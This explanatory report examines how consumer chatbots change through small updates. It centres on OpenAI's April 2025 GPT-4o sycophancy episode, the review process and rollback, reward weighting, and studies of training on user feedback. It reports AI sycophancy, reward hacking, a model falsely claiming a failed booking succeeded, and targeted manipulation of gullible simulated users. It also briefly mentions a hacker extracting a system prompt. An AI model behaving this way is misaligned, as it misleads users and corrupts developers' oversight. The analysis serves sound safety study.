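# Engagement optimization and small model updates in consumer chatbots as sources of safety lapses

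## How a consumer chatbot is changed after release

A consumer chatbot is a service, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, that answers people's messages with text from a large language model. The companies behind these services release new models under new names a few times a year, and they tie much of their publicly visible safety work to those launches. Between launches, they also retrain the model on users' reactions, rewrite its standing instructions, test variants on some users and switch which model answers by default. This raises the question of what safety review those changes receive.

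The question drew wide attention in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind most ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it had made the chatbot flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened and describes how the company builds and checks such updates. In a blog commentary with the same title, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) likened OpenAI's account to a good postmortem of a service outage.

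OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o between the model's launch in May 2024 and the start of May 2025, all focused on personality and helpfulness. By then, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). The company has since reported one billion weekly users in August 2026 and 1.2 billion by late September, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. A "small update" is a change to a deployed chatbot that its developer does not present as a new major model. Such an update can reach all of those users within a day or two.

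### The layers under one name

ChatGPT is a stack of parts, and OpenAI can replace any of them without renaming the product.

The lowest layer is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns a prompt into a reply. Changing the weights makes, strictly speaking, a different model, but the name often stays the same. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* contain six entries for general updates to GPT-4o between August 2024 and April 2025, though the company counted only five major ones. Outside programmers could reach the current version through one unchanging label, chatgpt-4o-latest, which Willison (2025) described as an alias for the model used in ChatGPT. By August 2026, OpenAI had two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in service at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguished them by month. People chatting on paid plans got the August version,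 while the coding tool Codex and the ChatGPT Work mode still ran on the July version.

A developer can also change a chatbot without retraining the model by editing its system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the service places before every conversation. OpenAI did so in May 2025 to make GPT-4o call its image generator when users wanted a picture, and again in January 2026 to make a later model, GPT-5.2 Instant, more conversational by default. Because these edits are fast, they are also useful in an emergency. During the April 2025 withdrawal, OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday night, but it began restoring the old weights on Monday and took around 24 hours to finish.

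Memory is information from a person's earlier conversations that the service stores and supplies to the model in later ones. Two people can therefore get different behaviour from the same weights and system prompt. OpenAI reported that memory made GPT-4o's flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Memory also makes testing harder, because a fresh account has none of the history that a regular user has built up over months.

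The remaining layer is the choice of which model answers. A user who never opens the model menu gets the developer's default, which OpenAI changes often. On 7 October 2026, it began moving ordinary chat to GPT-6, with one model (Sol) for most paying customers and another (Luna) for free users, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. The choice can also vary from message to message since GPT-5 arrived in August 2025 with a router, a component that sends each request either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the company trains the router continuously on signals including users' switches between models and their preferences among responses. The choice of model can therefore shift with user behaviour even when OpenAI releases no new chat model. Fortune (2025) reported that many customers, unaware of the router, thought GPT-5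 was a single model.

Because a chatbot can change in many ways while its name stays the same, users depend on the developer to tell them when something has changed. A silent update is a change in behaviour that the developer does not disclose to users when making it. In August 2024 the ChatGPT account on X announced that a new GPT-4o had been live "since last week", and Digital Trends (2024) reported that OpenAI declined to specify how it differed from the old one. OpenAI said it did not yet know how to measure and describe fine-grained changes in a model's behaviour. The Decoder mentioned that explanation again when covering the sparse notes for the April 2025 update. This is a safety concern because a developer who cannot say what has changed will also struggle to choose the right tests for it.

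### One update, from candidate changes to full rollout

OpenAI's May 2025 account describes a change to a model's weights from start to finish. It covers only one company's process at one time and includes no confirmation from an outside auditor.

To update a model, OpenAI often tests many small changes to the training process separately, then combines them. The April 2025 candidate included new ways of using user feedback, changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have caused harm when combined. This is a reason to test the combined model as well as the individual changes.

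Post-training takes a base model that has already learned the general patterns of language from a large body of data and shapes how it behaves as a chatbot. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from a broad set of ideal responses that people or existing models have written.

Next, developers train the model with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the training system scores them and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. These scores are called reward signals. Some can come from a direct check, such as whether a sum is right. Others come from a reward model, a separate model that developers train to predict a score, such as how likely users are to like a response. OpenAI said the things it takes into account include correctness, helpfulness, safety, users' approval and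 agreement with its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave.

Several signals act at once, so their relative weight matters. In a simplified form, the total reward for a response *y* to a prompt *x* is

R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)

where each *r* is one reward signal and each *w* is the weight that the developer gives it. OpenAI did not publish its actual formula or weights. The sum does show why adding a signal is never a purely local change: if the new term is large, every older term counts for proportionally less, although nobody has touched it. One risk is sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A signal that rewards approval can push towards it while the signals that held it back lose influence.

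The table lists the checks a candidate model goes through after training, as OpenAI described them in May 2025. Failing a "launch-blocking" check stops the release.

| Check | Which candidates | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations: tests on fixed prompts, before any user sees the model, covering maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | All | A proxy for how useful people will find the model |
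| Spot checks: experienced staff talk with the model at length | All | Human judgement of how it behaves, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks" |
| Safety evaluations | All | Launch-blocking, mostly for direct harm by malicious users; tests for hallucination and deception mainly track progress |
| Frontier-risk tests, for example on cyberattacks and bioweapons | Potentially frontier models | Show whether a release could enable severe harm |
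| Red teaming: testers inside and outside the company try to provoke harmful behaviour | Frontier models and risky new product surfaces | Tests resistance to known harms and looks for new ones |
| A/B test | Candidates that look like an improvement, after the safety checks | Shows how users react |

OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health, but it is unclear from its account whether a poor result would have blocked a launch.

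An A/B test is a live experiment in which randomly chosen users get different versions of a product and the developer compares their reactions. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses shown side by side, and patterns of use. Patterns of use can supply engagement metrics, which measure how much people use a product, such as the share who return daily. The company did not specify which ones it consulted. It described the test group only as a small number of users, but even one per cent of 500 million people would be five million people already using the new version.

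If the results satisfy the company, it releases the update to all users. In April 2025 this rollout took from Thursday to Friday. The company continues monitoring afterwards and sometimes finds problems that earlier checks missed. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags after the release of a version of another model, o4-mini, that was meant to improve the length of responses. OpenAI withdrew that version less than a week after deploying it.

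By this account, a small update went through offline evaluations, staff testing, safety evaluations and an A/B test before general release. Unless OpenAI judged the update potentially frontier or thought it introduced a risky new product surface, it did not go through frontier-risk tests or red teaming, and the company did not normally publish a report on it.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

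A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, when it tests for them, and what safeguards must follow. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI first applied the second version to a launch in April 2025, when it released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini nine days before the GPT-4o update. In the system card for those two models, OpenAI named three tracked categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and determined whether either model reached the threshold called High. In its August 2026 document, OpenAI described the High threshold for biology as meaningful help to novices in creating known severe threats, and the higher Critical threshold as help to experts in developing highly dangerous new ones. Because the tests are for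 catastrophic risks, a chatbot could flatter all its users, or deepen their emotional reliance on it, and stay below High in all three categories.

A system card is the public report on a model's safety testing, and an addendum reports on a changed version. The card covers more than the capability tests that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for. OpenAI's August 2026 card also includes results on disallowed content, factual errors, and simulated conversations about self-harm and emotional reliance. Cards have traditionally been limited because they describe a model only at launch. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* explains that OpenAI therefore opened a Safety Evaluations Hub in May 2025 and promised to update it periodically. That month, the company still published system cards only for "big new launches". It has since widened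 the practice, and the list in OpenAI's *Deployment safety* includes documents for October 2026 updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. However, a company may run tests without publishing a card, and the tests reported in a card may not be the right ones.

### Skipped, inapplicable and incomplete review

When an update goes wrong, people often complain that it "escaped" safety review. That can mean different things, each calling for different evidence and a different remedy.

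A developer skips a review when it releases a change without the review that its own policy or the law requires. This is the most serious accusation and the hardest for outsiders to prove, because they need both the wording of the rule, to show that it covered the update, and some record that the required tests did not happen.

A review is inapplicable when the rule requiring it does not cover the change. If a developer's policy requires frontier-risk tests only for potentially frontier models, the developer can retrain a chatbot's personality, judge that its dangerous capabilities have not changed, and release it without those tests and without breaking any of its commitments. Anyone who objects has to argue that the policy's scope is wrong, and the remedy is to change that scope.

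A developer's review of an update is incomplete if none of its tests checked for the harm that followed. Extending that review to more updates achieves little, because the same tests would miss the same fault again. Someone has to build a new test, and it will only matter if a failing result can stop a release.

By OpenAI's account, the April 2025 update was mainly a case of incomplete review. The company ran its usual checks, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. The frontier-risk tests may not have applied to the update either, since an update can fall outside one rule and inside another, but tests for cyberattacks and bioweapons would hardly have measured flattery. Better test coverage would not have solved the whole problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and the company released it anyway because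 users had reacted positively. Willison thought that releasing it despite the testers' concerns was the biggest mistake.

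## The April 2025 GPT-4o update and its rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI's update to GPT-4o replaced a version that was only four weeks old. OpenAI had released that version on 27 March, describing it as more intuitive and collaborative, better at following instructions and stronger at coding. OpenAI probably restored the March version after withdrawing the April update, so whether the withdrawal solved the problem depends partly on how the March version behaved.

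### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. In a three-sentence release note, the company told users that GPT-4o would be better at choosing when to save memories and at solving scientific and mathematical problems, and that subtle changes to its responses made it "more proactive" in guiding conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Neowin (2025) reported that the new version was available only in ChatGPT and not yet to outside programmers, and that OpenAI was not sharing benchmark results because the improvements were hard to quantify.

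OpenAI later wrote that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected a fairly subtle change. That is an odd description of a release its chief executive had advertised himself. The company also conceded that its release notes lacked detail, and it was right, because users could learn that something had changed without knowing what to watch for.

When a user complained that ChatGPT had been feeling "very yes-man-like lately", Altman replied that it "glazes too much", slang for gushing praise, and that he would fix it, NDTV reported. The Decoder's report on the launch already included this admission. OpenAI took longer to act. It monitored early usage, user feedback and internal signals for two days, and by Sunday staff could clearly see that the model was not behaving as they had intended.

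Meanwhile, users were posting examples, many of them to make fun of the chatbot. When one user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, ChatGPT replied that this might be closer to the truth than they realised, according to a Wall Street Journal report that To Vima republished in February 2026. VentureBeat (2025) collected more serious examples. ChatGPT praised the clarity and self-trust of a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions, and another user posted a reply that they described as openly endorsing terrorist ideas. Some of these users were trying to provoke the model, so the screenshots are evidence of what the update could produce but a poor guide to how often it did so.

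Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, called this a "first fix" and wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI did not publish either prompt, but Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the chatbot into revealing its instructions. Willison (2025) compared the leaked texts in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The new prompt replaced an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe" with one to engage warmly yet honestly and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

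OpenAI later confirmed that one careless sentence had not caused the whole episode, despite what the comparison suggested. Other observers reported that the "vibe" wording had been in the prompt for much longer, and Willison added a correction describing the edit as a temporary workaround while OpenAI restored the older model.

OpenAI intended its Sunday edit to the system prompt to remove much of the harm quickly, but there was good reason to treat the edit as temporary. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited by The Decoder, argued that once developers have fine-tuned a model to be sycophantic, the behaviour is in the weights and they cannot simply turn it off with a prompt. Joanne Jang, then head of OpenAI's Model Behavior team, similarly told Reddit users that system prompts can shape tone but are too blunt to teach a model something as delicate as disagreeing gracefully.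 In the GPT-5 system card that August, OpenAI also wrote that prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's output less than post-training does. The company did not publish a measurement of how much harm the Sunday edit removed.

OpenAI began the full rollback on Monday 28 April. It took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. Paying users got the older version back last. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that the rollback ended late on Tuesday 29 April. Some users therefore had the update for about four days, the last two with the edited prompt.

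OpenAI published its first explanation on Tuesday 29 April, and Jang answered questions on Reddit within hours of the rollback. The company published the longer account, with the list of checks, on Friday 2 May.

### What the checks found

OpenAI's post of 2 May describes the company's general review process and then what happened to this update. OpenAI reported the update's results for only some of the checks in that process, and described the rest only as general practice.

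| Check | What OpenAI reported for the April update |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally looked good, especially those testing behaviour |
| Staff spot checks | Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off; some were more concerned about tone and style |
| Launch-blocking safety evaluations | No separate result; the company referred to "positive evaluations" overall |
| Answers on suicide, health and other high-stakes subjects | No result |
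| Sycophancy evaluation | None existed in the deployment process |
| Frontier-risk tests | No statement on whether it ran them; reserved for potentially frontier models |
| Red teaming | No statement on whether it took place; reserved for frontier models and risky new product surfaces |
| A/B test | The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it |
| Public system card | Reserved for big new launches |

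The missing sycophancy test is hard to excuse as a failure of foresight. OpenAI's Model Spec dated 11 April 2025, two weeks before the release, already had a section on avoiding sycophancy, and the company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. It also had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance and the model's tendency to mirror its users, but their work was not yet part of the deployment process. Its competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that it was concerning for OpenAI to deploy a model whose goals so clearly differed from those the company wanted.

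A sycophancy test alone might not have stopped the release. OpenAI's results on hallucination and deception mostly did not block launches, and if it had treated a sycophancy score the same way, staff could have seen a bad score and released the update anyway.

The launch-blocking tests were also poorly suited to catching sycophancy because they focused on malicious users, while sycophancy harms people who ask ordinary questions in good faith. In one widely shared case that VentureBeat described, a user presented a gag business plan, and ChatGPT called it genius and suggested investing $30,000. The user was not attacking the system, and the conversation contained little that a test for forbidden content would have flagged.

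OpenAI's own categories suggest that an update like this one fell outside the checks it reserved for larger releases. In August 2024 it had told users that another GPT-4o update was "not a new frontier-class model". Red teaming was perhaps the reserved check most likely to find the fault, since its purpose includes looking for harms that nobody has listed yet. A tester who played a deluded user might have seen what the public saw that weekend, but this is speculation, and red teamers told to look for known kinds of misuse could have missed it too.

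### HH and the decision to launch

For seven months the public knew about the decision mainly from OpenAI. Then the New York Times published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, including executives, safety engineers and researchers. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The investigation largely confirms the company's outline and adds a good deal to it.

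By their account, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o for the April update, each with a slightly different training recipe. OpenAI picked a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations and A/B tested them on users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI had been less specific, listing "usage patterns" among the things it looks at in such tests. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who was overseeing the update.

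Model Behavior, the team responsible for the chatbot's tone, then ran the spot check. A team member told the reporters that the team had found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and inclined to validate the user in over-the-top language. The team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy, according to three employees, but OpenAI still released HH.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's post, which said that the company's hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The two accounts could both be literally true if staff discussed the problem on Slack and nobody recorded it as a test finding. But they give very different impressions of what the company knew. OpenAI describes a vague unease among testers that made sense only afterwards, while in the Times account the team responsible for judging the model's tone correctly identified the fault before release. The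 Times relies on a few unnamed people, and OpenAI is describing its own mistake. Test records or the Slack messages would settle the matter.

OpenAI wrote that it had to choose whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", that it launched because of the positive signals from users, and that this was the wrong call. Hill and Valentino-DeVries likewise write that performance metrics prevailed. Neither account identifies who made the decision or how much weight that person gave to daily return. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of the investigation, attributes the release to a management choice to prioritise engagement metrics. That reading is plausible but stronger than what employees reportedly said about HH, which is that it did better on return rates and that the company chose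 it.

OpenAI described its spot checks as a way to catch problems that automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss. The spot checks cannot do this if good results on those tests are enough to override the testers' concerns, because the problems they are meant to catch are the ones those tests miss. The launch was still partly defensible, given what OpenAI claims it knew. Some of the testers' concerns were about style, on which people differ, and a company could release few models if it held back every one that someone disliked.

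The Times investigation also casts doubt on OpenAI's presentation of the choice as one between launching the update and withholding it. If a handful of candidates had reached the A/B stage, the company may also have been able to release a runner-up that the testers liked better. OpenAI did not mention this option, and nobody outside the company knows whether any of the other candidates flattered users less.

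### The version that OpenAI restored

In its first post, OpenAI told users that they were back on "an earlier version with more balanced behavior" but did not date that version. According to the release notes, the company reverted "the most recent update" on 29 April, and the GPT-4o entry before that update is from 27 March, which suggests that the restored version dates from late March. The Times also reported that it was a late March version, which staff called GG, and the Wall Street Journal wrote that the company went back to a March version.

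Both newspapers say this version was also sycophantic. According to the Times, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost its gains in maths, science and coding. The Times bases its claim of sycophancy on a post by Altman. The Journal gives no source for the claim, and neither newspaper cites a test result.

Altman's post, which The Decoder reported on 28 April, is the best public evidence from inside the company that the sycophancy began before the 25 April update. He wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though he thought parts of them were very good. The last two updates were those of 27 March and 25 April. Altman may have used "couple" loosely in a quick reply to a public row, but he did write "updates" in the plural. The user who had complained to him about a yes-man also said "lately", which suggests the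 problem was older than the model released that day.

The problem may predate GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, confirmed that these emails had alerted the company to a new kind of behaviour. GG was available only for the last five days of March, so unless most of the emails arrived then, their senders had been talking to an older version.

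None of this contradicts OpenAI's statement outright. "More balanced" is a comparison with HH, and a model can be less sycophantic than HH and still flatter people a great deal. OpenAI also wrote in the GPT-5 system card that it had adjusted the system prompt of the model that remained in production, so the restored model may have behaved differently than it had in March.

That system card contains the closest thing to a measurement. OpenAI gave its models a fixed set of messages resembling real ChatGPT conversations and scored the responses for sycophancy, where lower is better. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, and the fast GPT-5 model that succeeded it scored 0.052. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic responses were 69% less common with the new model among free users and 75% among paying users. The older model was probably GG, because the release notes list no new GPT-4o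 model between the rollback and GPT-5, only an edit to its system prompt.

By OpenAI's measure, the restored version of GPT-4o was about three times as sycophantic as GPT-5. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-5, because OpenAI trained it using a sycophancy score as a reward signal. OpenAI gave no score for HH, the withdrawn update, so the comparison doesn't show how much the rollback reduced sycophancy.

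Outside testing supports the same conclusion but does not settle the question. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit that compared the chatbots in their ordinary chat interface, found more sycophancy and less pushback from GPT-4o than from GPT-5, though GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. By the time GPT-5 was available to compare, OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and then restored it after protests, so the model in the audit was not necessarily GG. On 8 May 2025, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025), Adler had already asked what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one, and whether going back to the older version had fixed anything.

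Researchers can no longer test the March version through OpenAI's API. OpenAI had offered it under the label chatgpt-4o-latest and planned to release a fixed, dated copy. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI never released that copy and removed the label on 17 February 2026, and the most recent fixed version of GPT-4o is still the one from November 2024.

Which version OpenAI restored matters because of how long people used it. HH was in general use for about four days. If the release notes are complete, GG was the default for four weeks before HH and for about 100 days after it, until GPT-5 arrived on 7 August. If the newspapers are right about GG, most of the flattery that ChatGPT's users received that year came from GG, which OpenAI never withdrew, and a small part came from HH.

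### An early assessment of the cause

OpenAI's explanation changed within a week. McLaughlin first pointed to the system message. On 29 April the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. On 2 May it blamed the combined effect of several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed these changes had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

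OpenAI called this an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a firmer conclusion, with a single cause. On the Monday of the rollback, OpenAI teams reviewed what had gone into HH and found that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

OpenAI could separate these explanations by retraining the model several times, leaving out one change each time, and measuring how sycophantic each version is. Neither of its posts reports such an experiment, and the GPT-5 system card's discussion of the episode covers remedies but not the cause. User feedback appears in every explanation after the first, so it is the most likely contributor, but how much it contributed is unknown.

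OpenAI described the thumbs signal as an addition in the April update, and Willison (2025) was surprised to read that the company had apparently never used the ratings this way before. If so, the signal cannot explain why GG, the March version, was sycophantic. An earlier use of user feedback may explain it. People involved in training GPT-4o told the Wall Street Journal that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their choices to train updates to the model. They did not specify which updates, but users' approval may well have been shaping GPT-4o before OpenAI added the thumbs signal.

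## How user feedback becomes a training signal

When someone clicks thumbs-up, the developer learns only that one person liked one reply at one moment. To train on such clicks, the developer has to turn millions of them into a score for replies that nobody has rated yet. It then has to decide how much weight to give that score relative to accuracy, safety and its other goals for the chatbot. OpenAI attributed its April 2025 mistake mainly to this weighting, but the scoring matters too, because a score built from users' approval will favour whatever users happened to approve of.

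### From clicks to a reward model

Users give feedback in two main forms. In a side-by-side comparison, a user sees two answers to the same message and picks one. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI used millions of these choices to train GPT-4o. A rating, such as a thumbs-up or a heart, applies to a single reply.

Developers usually learn from comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for turning pairwise choices into scores. The reward model gives each reply *y* in a conversation *x* a number r(x, y), and training adjusts those numbers until the formula

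P(user prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

fits users' choices as closely as possible. Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that users will pick A about 73% of the time. Single ratings have no second reply, so the reward model simply predicts the chance of approval:

P(user likes y) = σ(r(x, y))

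Comparisons between two answers give cleaner information than single ratings because both answers respond to the same message. A lone thumbs-up might reflect the subject, an earlier reply or the user's mood. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested how much this matters. They took a public set of paired choices, discarded one reply from each pair and trained a reward model on the rest. Its accuracy at picking the preferred answer was only 3% lower than that of a model trained on the full pairs. Thumbs and hearts are therefore good enough to train on, provided there are plenty of them.

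User feedback costs the developer almost nothing. The older method relies on paid annotators who follow written guidelines, and Han and colleagues argue that these annotators may not share ordinary users' priorities.

It is not entirely clear when OpenAI began using thumbs ratings in this way. On 29 April 2025, OpenAI described them as one of the signals it ordinarily used to teach models to apply the Model Spec. Three days later, it listed a reward based on thumbs ratings among the additions in the April update. Both statements can be true if the company had used the ratings differently before, perhaps to select training examples, but OpenAI did not explain the difference in the later post.

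### Adding up the rewards

Once the developer has a reward model for approval, it can add that model's score to the weighted sum R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …. Developers usually also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, so that training maximises

R(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives reply *y*, π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets how strict the penalty is. A reply loses points if the new model produces it much more often than the old one did. Averaged over replies, this is the Kullback–Leibler or KL penalty. It discourages strange text that happens to score well, but it applies equally to good and bad departures from the starting model.

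The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a user shows the chatbot a bad business plan. A candid reply scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and approval has a weight of *w*, the totals are

candid: 1.0 + 0.2w

flattering: 0.6 + 0.9w

The flattering reply scores higher once 0.7*w* exceeds 0.4, which happens when *w* passes 0.57. Suppose engineers have three separate changes, each adding 0.25 to the approval weight.

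| Changes included | Approval weight | Candid total | Flattering total | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.2% |
| Any one | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.825 | 1.2% |
| Any two | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 6.3% |
| All three | 0.75 | 1.15 | 1.275 | 28% |

The last column includes the penalty, assuming these are the only two possible replies, the starting model flatters 10% of the time, β is 0.1, and training reaches its optimum. At that optimum, each reply's probability is proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(R/β).

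Engineers who tested the changes one at a time or in pairs would see the candid reply win every time and flattery fall below its starting level. Adding the third change raises flattery to 28%, nearly three times its starting level. Measuring flattery directly would give an earlier warning, because each change multiplies the share of flattering replies by about five while the candid reply is still ahead.

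Only the ratio of the weights determines which reply scores higher. Keeping the approval weight at 0.5 but cutting the primary weight from 1 to 0.85 also makes the flattering reply score higher. This fits OpenAI's diagnosis that the primary signal had weakened. The company added that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

The example shows that such an interaction can arise under ordinary conditions, but not that one occurred. OpenAI did not identify the primary signal or explain how fresher data or changes to memory, which are not reward signals, could have weakened it. These changes may have altered the conversations on which the model trained, or contributed little.

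For many questions, the honest answer is also the one users approve of. A correct answer to a sum, for example, scores well on both honesty and approval, however the two are weighted. A model can therefore do well on tests made up largely of such questions even as its behaviour shifts in conversations where the user would rather hear something other than the honest answer.

### Meta's experiment with Love reactions

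Han and colleagues tested different weights on user feedback with real users of the Meta AI chatbot. These users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, or Love reaction.

The developer chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to return. Among new users, a 10-percentage-point higher share of hearted replies on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, even after controlling for first-day use, and people who like a chatbot will naturally both praise it and come back. But they show how an engagement metric can influence training without being a reward itself, when the developer uses it to decide which kind of approval to reward.

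Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart. The team assembled a million examples, 10% of which had received a heart, and trained a reward model to predict hearts. To check the model, they used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts measured in past A/B tests.

Han and colleagues recommended using the score to decide which models to release, because it could identify any version that would receive fewer hearts. They said developers should also check helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because the score alone would give too much weight to a positive tone. Without those checks, a release test based on the score would block models that pleased users less but would not catch models that flattered them too much.

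The team then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and changed only the weight on Love. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the training balanced three tasks rather than adding up three scores for every reply, as the simple formula would. In the A/B test, each version answered at least one million prompts from real users.

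| Version | Love weight | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain means about 13 hearts per 10,000 replies instead of 10. The moderate version's gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. That range is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though Meta assigned versions to users and one enthusiastic user can send many prompts.

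In offline evaluations, the aggressive version's helpfulness score fell by about 16%, which makes it hard to accept the paper's introductory claim that the gain in hearts came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The score is on an arbitrary scale, so the drop does not translate directly into what users would notice. The violation rate on adversarial prompts, also measured offline, rose by a little over one percentage point in both trained versions.

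The aggressive version also showed reward hacking, meaning it learned to raise its score without getting better at what the score was meant to measure. Users often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. The model began saying goodbye, and did so repeatedly when one user typed gibberish. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

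In this case, training on approval made the chatbot end conversations early, which complicates the idea that such training makes chatbots keep users talking. Rewarding longer conversations would presumably have caused the opposite fault, so it matters which signal a company uses.

Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, but they found that the tone became more cheerful and that hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, and it sometimes gave correct refusals lower scores because users rarely reward refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped. The team left the bias in place and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it, an arrangement similar to the one OpenAI believes failed in April 2025.

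They also proposed, but did not test, rewarding Love only when a reply already scores high on helpfulness. In a weighted sum, enough approval can make up for any loss elsewhere, but it can't make up for a helpfulness score below a required minimum. If the business-plan example required a primary score of at least 0.8, the flattering reply would lose at any approval weight.

### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

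Meta's three versions gave the Love reward modestly different weights, and other rewards always counteracted it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a more extreme case, in which user approval is the only reward and training continues until approval stops rising. They simulated the users with other language models because experimenting on real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. The results are early, and most come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training.

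The procedure ran in rounds. The model talked with simulated users, the users gave the equivalent of thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers retrained the model on those ratings and started again. There were four kinds of conversation, and harmful behaviour appeared in all of them, in some cases within a few rounds:

- In therapy-style conversations, the model encouraged users who wanted approval for drug use, violence or theft.
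- When a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, it claimed that the booking had succeeded.
- When a user was undecided about a harmful action, it left out the bad consequences and made the user more likely to go ahead.
- On political questions, it agreed with the user's views however extreme they were.

The researchers partly built in this outcome, because their simulated users approved of such replies. They concede that the setting with the undecided users was unrealistic. The experiment tested whether training on feedback would teach the model to give harmful replies despite its earlier safety training, and it did. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters gave similar results.

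In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of the simulated users gave approval when the model validated something harmful. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Their background descriptions made them easy to identify by implying that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. But Williams and colleagues report that the effect persisted when they removed the hint about gullibility.

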